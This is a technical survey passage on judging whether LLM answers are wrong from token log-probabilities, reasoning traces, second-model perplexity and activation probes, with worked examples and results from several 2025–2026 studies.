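Formatting tokens can be near certain even when the server doesn't constrain the output. In the forum thread *How do logprobs work for chat completion API (for GPT-4.1)*, a contributor asked whether a cashew apple is a berry and told the model in the prompt to reply in JSON. In GPT-4.1's reply, the three tokens before the answer each had a logprob of 0.0. GPT-4.1 gave the answer, "no", a probability of 90.5%, and GPT-4o gave it 67.9%. For GPT-4o, the perplexity of that one token is 1.47, but averaging its logprob with those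 of three certain tokens lowers the perplexity to 1.10.

That dilution can also change how answers rank if they differ in length. Suppose one answer is a single token with a logprob of −0.4, and another has four tokens with logprobs totaling −1.2. The first has the lower mean logprob, −0.4 against −0.3, so it looks riskier. Adding ten formatting tokens to each, all with a probability of 1, changes the means to −0.036 and −0.086, and the second answer then looks riskier. The added tokens don't change the sequence probability or the minimum token probability. A detector that uses the mean should average only the logprobs of tokens inside the answer field.

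Finding those tokens takes some care. The user who started the thread had asked GPT-4.1 for a score from 1 to 10. The model nearly always wrote "8", but the reported probability for "8" was about one in a hundred billion. The reply said the user had probably read the list for the wrong position, perhaps that of the space before the number. In the cashew example, the contributor also made small changes to the prompt's formatting, which moved the answer by one token and raised its probability to 99.8%, so a threshold chosen with one version of a prompt may not suit another.

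### Different numbers for the same request

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly for two weeks in August 2025. The logprob of each possible next token fluctuated around an average, partly because batches change and partly because successive requests often go to different processors.

Rounding can turn a tiny numerical difference between runs into a visible change in probability. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's logits are in BF16 format, in which values between 16 and 32 are one eighth apart. In the cashew example, GPT-4o's logprobs for "no" and "yes" differ by exactly 0.75, or six such steps. If numerical noise moved one logit to a neighbouring value, the probability of "no" would change from 67.9% to either 65.1% or 70.6%. A detector with a threshold of 70% would then flag the answer on some runs and pass it on others.

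This noise matters only for answers close to the threshold. A developer can repeat a few dozen test requests to measure how much the probability varies, and send a reviewer every answer whose probability is within that amount of the threshold.

A change to the model or the server is more serious because it can shift every score in the same direction. Suppose a detector flags one-word answers with a probability below 0.70, and the model gives its answer a probability of 0.65 and the only alternative 0.35. An update that multiplies all the logits by 1.5 raises the answer's probability to 0.72. The detector no longer flags the answer, although the model writes the same word and is no more likely to be right.

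*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* measured how often such changes happen by checking 189 model endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. It identified 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 a year, while none of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a change. The same model can also be stable with one provider and not with another, as the study found a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service but none in the version of GPT-4o it followed at OpenAI.

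No provider confirmed any of these changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The true rate could be higher, because the researchers counted a change only if the average logprobs moved by more than 1.0, a factor of about 2.7 in probability. Many of the tokens in that average were unlikely, and their logprobs can change a lot with little effect on which token the model writes.

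Hourly monitoring with this method would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Each call sends the model a fixed test prompt rather than checking a user's answer. An alarm shows only that something has changed, so the developer then has to score a stored set of labelled questions again to see whether the threshold still works.

### Answers that follow reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, each logprob in the answer is conditional on that reasoning. Let $x$ be the question, $r$ the reasoning and $a$ the answer. The returned probability is $P(a \mid x, r)$, but the model's overall probability of giving that answer is an average over all the reasoning it might have written:

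$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

Suppose a model's reasoning on a maths problem leads to 12 in 60% of runs and to 15 in the other 40%. Once the reasoning has ended with "so the total is 15", the model will almost certainly write 15 as its answer. The user sees a probability of perhaps 0.99 for whichever answer the reasoning reached, although the model's overall probability is about 0.60 for 12 and 0.40 for 15. The returned probability mostly measures whether the answer agrees with the reasoning.

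In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested this on open-weight models that answer questions about images. They compared the same models with and without an instruction to reason first, on four datasets covering general knowledge, visual maths, university-level exam questions and pet breeds. They computed every confidence score from the tokens of the final answer. They judged each score by how much of the possible reduction in errors a user would get by rejecting the least confident answers. This measure depends on how well the score ranks answers, not on whether it is calibrated.

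Without reasoning, sequence probability, perplexity and mean token entropy were often the best scores. With reasoning, they became much worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, even where accuracy improved. In one example, a model gave a length as 3 inches when the correct answer was 2. It made the same mistake with and without reasoning, but its confidence in "3" rose sharply as the reasoning converged on that figure and ended up higher than without reasoning.

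Longer reasoning went with lower confidence on average, so the number of tokens did not cause the problem. Agreement among ten sampled answers remained reliable, as the formula would suggest, because each sample has its own reasoning. But sampling ten answers breaks the rule against extra calls.

The study also found that reasoning lowered the total risk of accepting a wrong answer on the maths and exam questions, because the models made fewer mistakes and this outweighed the weaker detection. A developer who cares mainly about the final error rate may therefore still prefer reasoning.

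Welch and colleagues saw the same problem whether they used an ordinary model prompted to reason or a model trained to reason. This matters for OpenAI's models, which return logprobs only with reasoning off. If a developer turns reasoning off but asks the model to work step by step before answering, the logprobs of the final answer will still depend on the written steps. Asking for the answer first and the explanation afterward avoids this, but loses any accuracy the working would have added.

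### Scores over the reasoning itself

If the final answer's tokens are nearly certain, the doubt may still show in the tokens that led to it. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) scores the reasoning with a measure it calls token confidence:

$$c_t = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln p_t^{(j)}$$

The sum runs over the $k$ most likely tokens at position $t$. When one token has nearly all the probability, the others have very low logprobs, so $c_t$ is high. The formula works only with raw logprobs from unrestricted text, because any token ruled out by a cut-off or a schema has a logprob of minus infinity, which makes the average infinite.

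The average of this measure over the whole reasoning was higher for correct attempts than for incorrect ones. But that average can hide a low-confidence passage among many confident ones, so the method, DeepConf, also averages over a moving window of 2,048 tokens and takes the lowest average.

In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) tested whether that score measures anything beyond the length of the reasoning. A small open-weight reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters attempted 200 competition problems (MATH500) and 300 school problems (GSM8K), 16 times each. The table gives AUROCs for telling right attempts from wrong ones at the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems don't affect them.

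| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average confidence in a 2,048-token window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length alone, with shorter attempts ranked as safer | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest average confidence, with the effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Once text length was controlled for, the confidence score was no better than guessing. The cause is partly statistical. Confidence drifts slowly up and down as the model writes, and a longer text has more chances to contain a low stretch. Mallappa confirmed this within single attempts. On MATH500, the lowest average confidence over a stretch fell by 0.74 as the text grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, but by only 0.15 when the same values were shuffled.

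A few differences between right and wrong attempts did not depend on length. Confidence dropped sharply at words such as "Wait", where the model reconsidered its work, and recovered over about 50 tokens. The drop looked the same in right and wrong attempts, but the wrong ones contained somewhat more of these words. Confidence also fluctuated more rapidly from one token to the next in wrong attempts. This fluctuation was a weak signal of error, with an AUROC of about 0.55 after correction for length, and combining it with length ranked the attempts no better than length alone.

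These results come from one small model, and only 31 MATH500 problems and 96 GSM8K problems had both right and wrong attempts to compare. The test also deliberately removed differences in difficulty between questions, which can help a detector that scores one answer to each of many questions. Still, length is the baseline that a confidence score has to beat, and measuring it requires no logprobs.

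The same caution applies to detectors that learn from the sequence of confidence values. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes one that receives neither the question nor any of the text. It could still learn from the text's length, because the sequence has one value per token.

It is unclear whether scoring the reasoning or the answer works better. Welch and colleagues scored final answers about images, while Mallappa scored entire attempts at maths problems. A developer with open weights and visible reasoning can calculate both scores from the same logprobs, then use labelled answers to compare how well each score and length predict errors.

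### How later training changes the probabilities

A model first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining, which encourages calibrated probabilities. Suppose that, for a certain kind of question, answer A is correct 70% of the time and answer B 30%. If the model gives A a probability of $p$, its average penalty in pretraining is

$$-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$$

This is lowest when $p$ is exactly 0.7.

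Later training often uses reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people or automatic checks judge to be good. If answer A is correct 70% of the time and answer B is correct the other 30%, a model can give A with probability $p$ and B with probability $1-p$. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is $0.7p + 0.3(1-p)$, or $0.3 + 0.4p$. This is highest when $p$ is 1, so the training pushes the model to give A every time, although A is still wrong 30% of the time.

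Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If $\beta$ is the strength of the standard penalty, the best odds for A are the original odds multiplied by $\exp(0.4/\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.2$, the probability of A rises from 0.70 to about 0.95. On another question, where the original probability was an equally well-calibrated 0.60, it rises to 0.80. Both probabilities are now too high, but the first is still higher than the second.

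OpenAI reported this kind of calibration loss in its 2023 GPT-4 technical report. On multiple-choice exam questions, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, but later training made the match much worse.

Newer evidence suggests that ranking can get worse too. Welch and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, one trained to follow instructions and one trained to reason. Scores based on answer tokens ranked errors less well in the reasoning version, and the decline was larger than when the instruction version was only prompted to reason. The comparison can't separate the effect of the training from that of the reasoning it produces, since the two versions differ in both.

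### What a fitted threshold can repair

If a distortion applies the same increasing function to every score, the ranking stays the same, and the developer can choose a new threshold from labelled answers. Uniform overconfidence after reinforcement learning is one example, and temperature is another if the answer is a one-token label with only two possible values. At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90 become 0.69, 0.94 and 0.99 after processing, so a threshold of 0.80 moves to 0.94.

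With open-ended answers, the effect of temperature depends on the alternatives, as it did at the contested and scattered positions. Temperature can therefore change how answers rank by the written token's logprob, and no threshold on that logprob can restore the original order. A user can reverse the change only with the whole distribution, by raising every processed probability to the power $T$ and rescaling.

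Some distortions destroy information completely. When a schema or a cut-off gives both a right and a wrong answer a probability of 1, labelled examples can't separate them. Probabilities after reasoning are a less extreme case. Values such as 0.999 and 0.9999 still differ, and a threshold could use the difference if it were related to correctness, but the results from Welch and colleagues suggest that this relationship is much weaker than without reasoning. A schema that removes 60% of the probability on one question and 2% on another also changes the order of the answers, and the returned numbers don't show which questions it affected.

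A developer can use a stored set of labelled questions to diagnose a problem after an update. If AUROC is unchanged but the share of flagged answers has moved, a new threshold is enough. If AUROC has fallen, the detector needs a different score or additional features, such as the length of the reasoning. The labelled answers have to come from the same prompt, output format, temperature and software version as the answers the detector will check.

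## Confident errors: what a model's own confidence cannot show

No threshold can separate a right answer from a wrong one with the same score. Confident errors, which are wrong answers that a model gives high probability, are therefore the main objection to every detector that relies on the model's own probabilities. The objection matters more when a larger share of the model's errors are confident, and that share varies widely between models and tasks.

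### The argument

The argument has four premises:

1. A confidence score depends only on the probabilities a model gave to its own tokens.
2. A model gives high probability to some wrong answers.
3. It gives equally high probability to some right answers.
4. A threshold treats answers with equal scores alike.

Any threshold that flags a confident wrong answer also flags the right answers with the same score. Better calibration doesn't remove the problem, because even a perfectly calibrated model can give right and wrong answers the same score.

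The premise most open to question is that right and wrong answers have equally high scores. Real scores vary, and if a model gives its confident errors about 0.97 and most of its right answers about 0.995, a threshold of 0.98 separates them well. The argument therefore applies in full only where the two sets of scores overlap, and the size of that overlap has to be measured. The argument also doesn't settle whether a second model, or the first model's activations, could separate answers that have the same output probability.

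### An example with 1,000 answers

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. It is unsure about 120 of the wrong answers, but it gives the other 80 the same high probability as the 800 right answers. The best threshold, just below that high probability, flags the 120 uncertain errors, or 60% of all errors, and no right answers. A threshold high enough to catch the other 80 errors would flag all 1,000 answers.

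The detector is still useful. Without it, 20% of the answers are wrong. Among the 880 answers it doesn't flag, 9.1% are wrong.

A real model is also unsure about some of its right answers. If it is unsure about 200 of the 800, the same threshold flags 320 answers, of which 200 are false alarms. Of the answers it doesn't flag, 11.8% are wrong.

Confident errors also limit AUROC. Suppose that a share $c$ of the errors rank no better than chance against right answers. Even if the score ranks all the other errors perfectly,

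$$\text{AUROC} \le (1-c) + \tfrac{1}{2}c = 1 - \tfrac{c}{2}$$

The table shows how the result changes with the number of confident errors when all 800 right answers are confident.

| Confident errors out of 200 | Most errors a threshold can catch | Error rate among unflagged answers | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 2.4% | 0.95 |
| 80 | 120 | 9.1% | 0.80 |
| 160 | 40 | 16.7% | 0.60 |

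### How many errors are confident

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, measured the share for one kind of error, in which a model gives a wrong answer although it knows the right one. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it consistently answered a direct question correctly. They then asked the same question in a more natural, harmless prompt and looked for wrong answers.

Simhi and colleagues tested models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families on two sets of factual questions. They measured confidence by the probability of the first answer token, the margin between the top two candidates, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Depending on the model, the questions and the measure, 9% to 43% of the errors were on the confident side of the threshold.

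When Simhi and colleagues compared different styles of prompt, these errors overlapped much more than random sets of errors of the same size, so the confident errors were not just random noise. For Llama 3.1 8B on one of the datasets, the overlap was 26%, compared with 5% for the random sets.

Training Mistral to follow instructions made it more confident in its errors. About 20% of the original model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. A larger model did not solve the problem either. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 was about as confident in its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version.

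The 9% to 43% range leaves out errors on questions whose answer the model never knew, including those where it had learned a false answer. The researchers also chose prompts that would produce errors, so the share in ordinary use may differ.

### How likely a second model finds the answer

If two answers have the same score from the model that wrote them, another model may still give them different probabilities. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested this idea. A second model reads the question and the finished answer in a single pass, without writing anything. Let $q_t$ be the probability it gives to the answer's token at position $t$, and let $T$ be the number of tokens. Cross-model perplexity is

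$$\text{CMP} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln q_t\Big)$$

Cross-model entropy uses the same pass but averages the second model's token entropy, $H^{(2)}_t$:

$$\text{CME} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H^{(2)}_t$$

In the paper's illustration, Llama 3 8B confidently gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. The right answer is 1941. Suppose each year is one token and Llama gave "1942" a probability of 0.95. Its own perplexity is then 1.05, which suggests no error. If the second model gives "1942" a probability of 0.05 and "1941" a probability of 0.95, cross-model perplexity is 20. If Llama had written "1941" with the same confidence, both perplexities would be 1.05.

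Cross-model entropy would be 0.20 for both years, because the entropy at a position depends only on the text before it. For a one-token answer, the entropy measures the second model's uncertainty about the question but not how much probability that model gives the answer.

Gorbett and Jana tested up to 15 pairs of models per dataset, drawn from seven open-weight models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. The second model in each pair was at least as accurate as the first. The datasets were MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), TriviaQA (with and without a source passage) and GSM8K (school maths problems). The table gives AUROCs averaged over the pairs.

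| Score | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own entropy | 0.595 | 0.732 | 0.779 | 0.584 |
| Model's own perplexity | 0.607 | 0.658 | 0.687 | 0.533 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.727 | 0.656 | 0.750 | 0.623 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.625 | 0.743 | 0.738 | 0.621 |

The second model helped most on MMLU, where cross-model perplexity scored 0.13 higher than the first model's own entropy. The gain on maths was small. On trivia questions without a passage, the first model's own entropy had the highest average.

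A more accurate second model did not help on MMLU. Some of the best results there came from models of similar size made by different companies, perhaps because their training led to different mistakes. On trivia, cross-model perplexity worked better when the second model was much more accurate than the first, which makes sense if detecting the errors requires facts that the first model lacks.

The second model made detection worse in some pairs. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral 7B's trivia answers with a passage, cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.421, while Mistral's own entropy reached 0.847. Gorbett and Jana suggest that the two models have similar gaps in their knowledge, but that can't be the full explanation, because Mistral's own perplexity scored 0.301 on the same answers. Perplexity and entropy usually rise and fall together when a model always writes its most likely token,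 so Gorbett and Jana may have calculated perplexity incorrectly for some models, or the format of the answers may have distorted it.

Another weakness of cross-model perplexity is that differences in wording can raise it even when both models give the same fact. For example, perplexity rises if the answer is "It's Canberra" and the second model's most likely answer is "Canberra".

### Whether a model's own scores are blind

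Gorbett and Jana write that when a model is confidently wrong, its own uncertainty scores are "blind to this case by construction", because a confident model has low entropy whether its answer is right or wrong. This is true by definition for errors with the same entropy as right answers, but it doesn't show that most errors are of this kind.

The trivia results show that the claim can be a poor description of a model's errors in general. When Llama 3 8B was given a source passage, its own entropy had an AUROC of 0.859 and its own perplexity had one of 0.885. By the formula above, an AUROC of 0.885 means that at most 23% of the errors can rank no better than chance. Llama's own perplexity beat both scores from Qwen2.5-7B (0.772 and 0.875). Cross-model entropy with Mistral 7B as the second model did better than all of these, at 0.922.

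Some of Llama's errors may reflect format more than false beliefs. It answered 67% of the trivia questions correctly without a passage but only 43% with one, although a passage should help. The study limited trivia answers to eight tokens, which might have cut off longer answers. But the model's own scores also did well without passages. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, entropy scored 0.840 and perplexity scored 0.851.

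The best evidence that a model's own confidence can fail to reveal its errors comes from OLMo, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. On MMLU, OLMo's mean token entropy detected errors no better than guessing (AUROC 0.503), while cross-model perplexity from Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.896. Semantic entropy, which samples ten answers from OLMo itself, scored 0.695, so OLMo's probabilities did contain some information about its errors that mean token entropy seems to have missed.

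The study also compared the answers that only the first model got wrong with the rest. For OLMo on MMLU, with Llama 3 8B as the second model, average cross-model perplexity was about nine times as high on these answers, while OLMo's own entropy was about the same. The study treats them as confident errors, but it selected them by which model was wrong, not by the first model's confidence. A few extreme values can also heavily influence average perplexity. A stricter test would take only the answers to which the first model gave, say, at least 95% probability, and measure how well the second model ranks them.

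### What the second model costs

The method requires one pass of a second model whose probabilities the developer can read, usually an open-weight one. The developer needs only the text of the answer from the model that wrote it, so the method works with GPT-6 Astra or Claude without an extra call to either.

However, Gorbett and Jana never tested a second model that was clearly weaker than the first. A developer checking one of the strongest closed models would usually have only a weaker model to check it with. Cross-model perplexity might then be high because the weaker model doesn't know the answer.

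Asking the second model directly whether an answer was correct worked badly. The probability it gave to "Yes" had an average AUROC of 0.518 on MMLU and 0.603 on GSM8K. Pinocchio's much better results suggest that a second model needs training to judge answers this way.

Having the second model answer the question itself can be worth the extra compute. On GSM8K, checking whether the two models' answers matched gave an AUROC of 0.898, compared with 0.623 for cross-model perplexity. This method needs no extra call to the model being checked, but the second model has to write a full solution.

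### A theorem about long outputs

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove that a low average perplexity can hide an error. Their task is to copy a string of zeros and ones. Suppose there is an infinitely long string, and the model can correctly copy its first $N$ bits for every $N$, always giving the correct next bit a probability of at least $1-\gamma$. The proof then has three steps:

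1. Take a long section of that string and flip one bit. The new string differs from the old one in only a tiny fraction of positions.
2. An earlier theorem shows that, for this type of model, such a small change in a long input barely changes the output probabilities. The model therefore still writes the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong.
3. Calculate perplexity on the bits the model should have written. Only one of them has a low probability, and its effect on the average shrinks as the string gets longer.

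The result is that, for any small number $\epsilon$, every sufficiently long length has a string that the model copies incorrectly although

$$\ln \text{PPL} < -\ln(1-\gamma) + \epsilon$$

If the model is certain of every bit in the original string ($\gamma = 0$), the perplexity of the incorrectly copied strings approaches 1.

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.0001 to the flipped bit and 0.9999 to each correct bit. Perplexity is then 2.5 for a 10-bit sequence, which would stand out, but only 1.009 for a 1,000-bit sequence.

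This perplexity is computed on the bits the model should have written, so an error detector, which has only the bits the model did write, can't use it. But the proof also applies to detectors. Because the output probabilities barely change, the model gives high probability to the wrong bit it writes. The written answer then looks almost as confident as a correct copy of the original string, and even the minimum token probability doesn't reveal the error. The theorem's assumptions therefore guarantee that some confident errors exist.

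They don't show how common such errors are. The theorem needs only one incorrectly copied string at each sufficiently long length, and its assumptions exclude most of the cases in which confidence scores work well:

- The output must be long. In a short factual answer, one doubtful token can have a large effect on perplexity.
- The model must copy every length of an infinite string correctly, while real models accept inputs of limited length.
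- The model must always write its most likely token. With random sampling, the conclusion holds only under further conditions.
- The model must be a decoder-only transformer with position embeddings of a certain kind. Most current language models meet this condition.

Veličković and colleagues also tested Gemma 3 4B on the task. They compared a string of zeros with a string of zeros ending in a 1. As the strings grew longer, the chance of copying the final 1 fell sharply, while the perplexities of the two strings moved closer together. The results were noisy, partly because Gemma sometimes tried to end its answer early.

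### When the prompt lacks a definition

A model can also be confidently wrong because it hasn't seen a fact it needs. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, give the example of a contract that defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in Exhibit A. Another clause requires a distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. A model that sees only this clause may wrongly conclude that the distributor must also report use of a similar name that isn't on the list, since that reading fits the clause.

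The main test used invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Some terms were common words with new meanings, some were invented words, and some kept their usual meaning. The models answered multiple-choice questions without seeing the definitions. The table gives their error rates.

| Type of term | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
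| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

Common words with new meanings caused more errors than invented ones, presumably because an unknown word at least suggests that something is missing.

Wu and Xiao then tested whether DeepSeek's behaviour could be used to detect its errors. Disagreement among ten sampled answers, the entropy of those answers and the model's stated confidence each had an AUROC of about 0.62. For common words with new meanings, the AUROC fell to 0.557 for both disagreement and entropy, and to 0.463 for stated confidence. On the full set of questions, the model initially made 229 errors and repeated 93 of them in all ten samples.

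The study does not directly measure how well token probabilities would work, because none of these scores uses them. But if all ten samples give the same answer, the model's overall probability of giving it is probably high, so a score based on that probability is unlikely to do much better.

A second model may not help much either. DeepSeek also missed 78% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra got wrong, when 29% would be expected if the two models' errors were unrelated. Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model, read the same questions, and its uncertainty predicted errors on the redefined words with AUROCs of only 0.537 and 0.523, where 0.5 is chance. Wu and Xiao did not test cross-model perplexity on the written answers, but that method can't flag an error that both models make with the same confidence.

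Giving the model the definition worked much better than trying to detect that it lacked one. DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 70% to 97% when it was given the original definition, but only to 71% when it wrote its own without the original. With definitions supplied, the stated confidence of another model, Jev, also became a better guide to its errors, with AUROC rising from 0.643 to 0.815.

Definitions helped less with real contracts. GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy rose only from 79% to 84%, because the added text corrected 163 errors but made 83 right answers wrong. Language models wrote most of the questions and answer keys. One author checked 27 of them, mostly disputed cases, and judged 14 invalid or unsupported by the source. Removing those 14 barely changed the rankings, but most of the other keys remain unchecked.

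The ideal score $P(\text{wrong} \mid I)$ depends only on the information in $I$, which does not include a missing definition. A detector could learn that capitalised terms in contracts are risky, but it couldn't work out from the clause alone what "Trademarks" means. For this kind of error, a developer will probably gain more from finding the definition and adding it to the prompt than from a better confidence score.

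### Combining samples with other models' answers

Repeated sampling misses errors that a model makes every time. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, add answers from other models to address this. Let $s_{\text{self}}$ be the average similarity in meaning among one model's answers to a question, and $s_{\text{cross}}$ the average similarity between its answers and those of a group of models. The total uncertainty is

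$$U = \underbrace{(1-s_{\text{self}})}_{\text{disagreement with itself}} + \underbrace{(s_{\text{self}}-s_{\text{cross}})}_{\text{extra disagreement with others}} = 1-s_{\text{cross}}$$

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its disagreement with itself is zero. But if that answer's similarity to the other models' answers is only 0.2, the total uncertainty is still 0.8.

The main tests used five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. The combined score used two answers from each of the five models, while the comparison score used ten answers from one model. The combined score had a higher average AUROC on all ten tasks. Its lead was 0.15 on questions that combine several facts and 0.13 on translation, but small on maths and on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. On a set of hard factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o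 and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Hamidieh and colleagues also looked at the 5% of answers on which a model agreed with itself most. Among these, other models disagreed significantly more with the wrong answers than with the right ones. This tests confident errors more directly than the averages over all answers do, and it supports the idea that other models can catch some of these errors.

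The method breaks the rule against extra calls because it samples the original model repeatedly. A developer could avoid the repeated sampling by comparing just the original answer with answers from other models, much as Gorbett and Jana did with one other model. Both versions fail when the models make the same mistake, and both can raise false alarms on tasks such as summarisation, where good answers often differ.

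### What activations can add

One reply to the argument is that a probe might tell right answers from wrong ones even when their output probabilities are the same. The clearest evidence comes from Simhi and colleagues, who measured what share of confident errors each method caught when the model had shown that it knew the right answer. Confidence-based methods did well on errors overall but much worse on confident ones, while probes did almost as well on confident errors as on others. Training a probe on more examples of confident errors improved the results further, but only by 1% to 5% over existing methods, and many confident errors still went undetected.

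For errors in general, activations often add little to the information already in the output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) tested this in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, using two open-weight models on cybersecurity tasks. They built a detector from the prompt, the answer's text, token scores, stated confidence and agreement among samples, then added a probe's score. The detector had to find made-up identifiers for attack techniques and software weaknesses in one task, and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in the other. The table gives AUROCs.

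| Model and task | Output information | Activations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 |

The probes were very good at finding made-up identifiers, but the output detector had already found nearly all of them. Activations added more on multiple-choice questions. Part of Llama's gain there came from leaving out the explanations it wrote with its answers, and including them reduced the gain from 0.060 to 0.039. The output detector also used repeated samples. When Li, Ma and Wang removed the token scores and sampling information, activations added more, although the combined detector became less accurate. A developer who can't make the extra calls needed for repeated sampling might therefore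 gain somewhat more from a probe than the table shows.

Probes can also do worse than simple scores. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) tested them on calls to software tools, including cases where an attacker had tampered with the input. For Qwen2.5-7B, the token entropy of the tool calls beat the probe in all four settings. In one of them, entropy had an AUROC of 0.782 and the probe had 0.575.

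*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* found that hidden states added little to early predictions across different questions after accounting for question difficulty. However, they could still help distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) asked three open-weight models obscure factual questions and sampled five more answers to each. They called an error confident if at least four of the five samples repeated it and none of the answers was correct. They then shifted the models' activations in a direction associated with not knowing the answer. This made the models decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often on uncertain errors, but only 2 to 5 points more often on confident ones. The result suggests that many confident errors lack the internal signs of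 not knowing the answer, though it doesn't rule out a probe that could detect them.

A model's activations can therefore reveal only some confident errors. They work best when the model has learned the right fact but writes something else. If it has learned a falsehood, its activations may resemble those for a true fact. If the prompt lacks a definition the model needs, the activations can't supply it. For users of closed models, checking answers with a second model is more practical.
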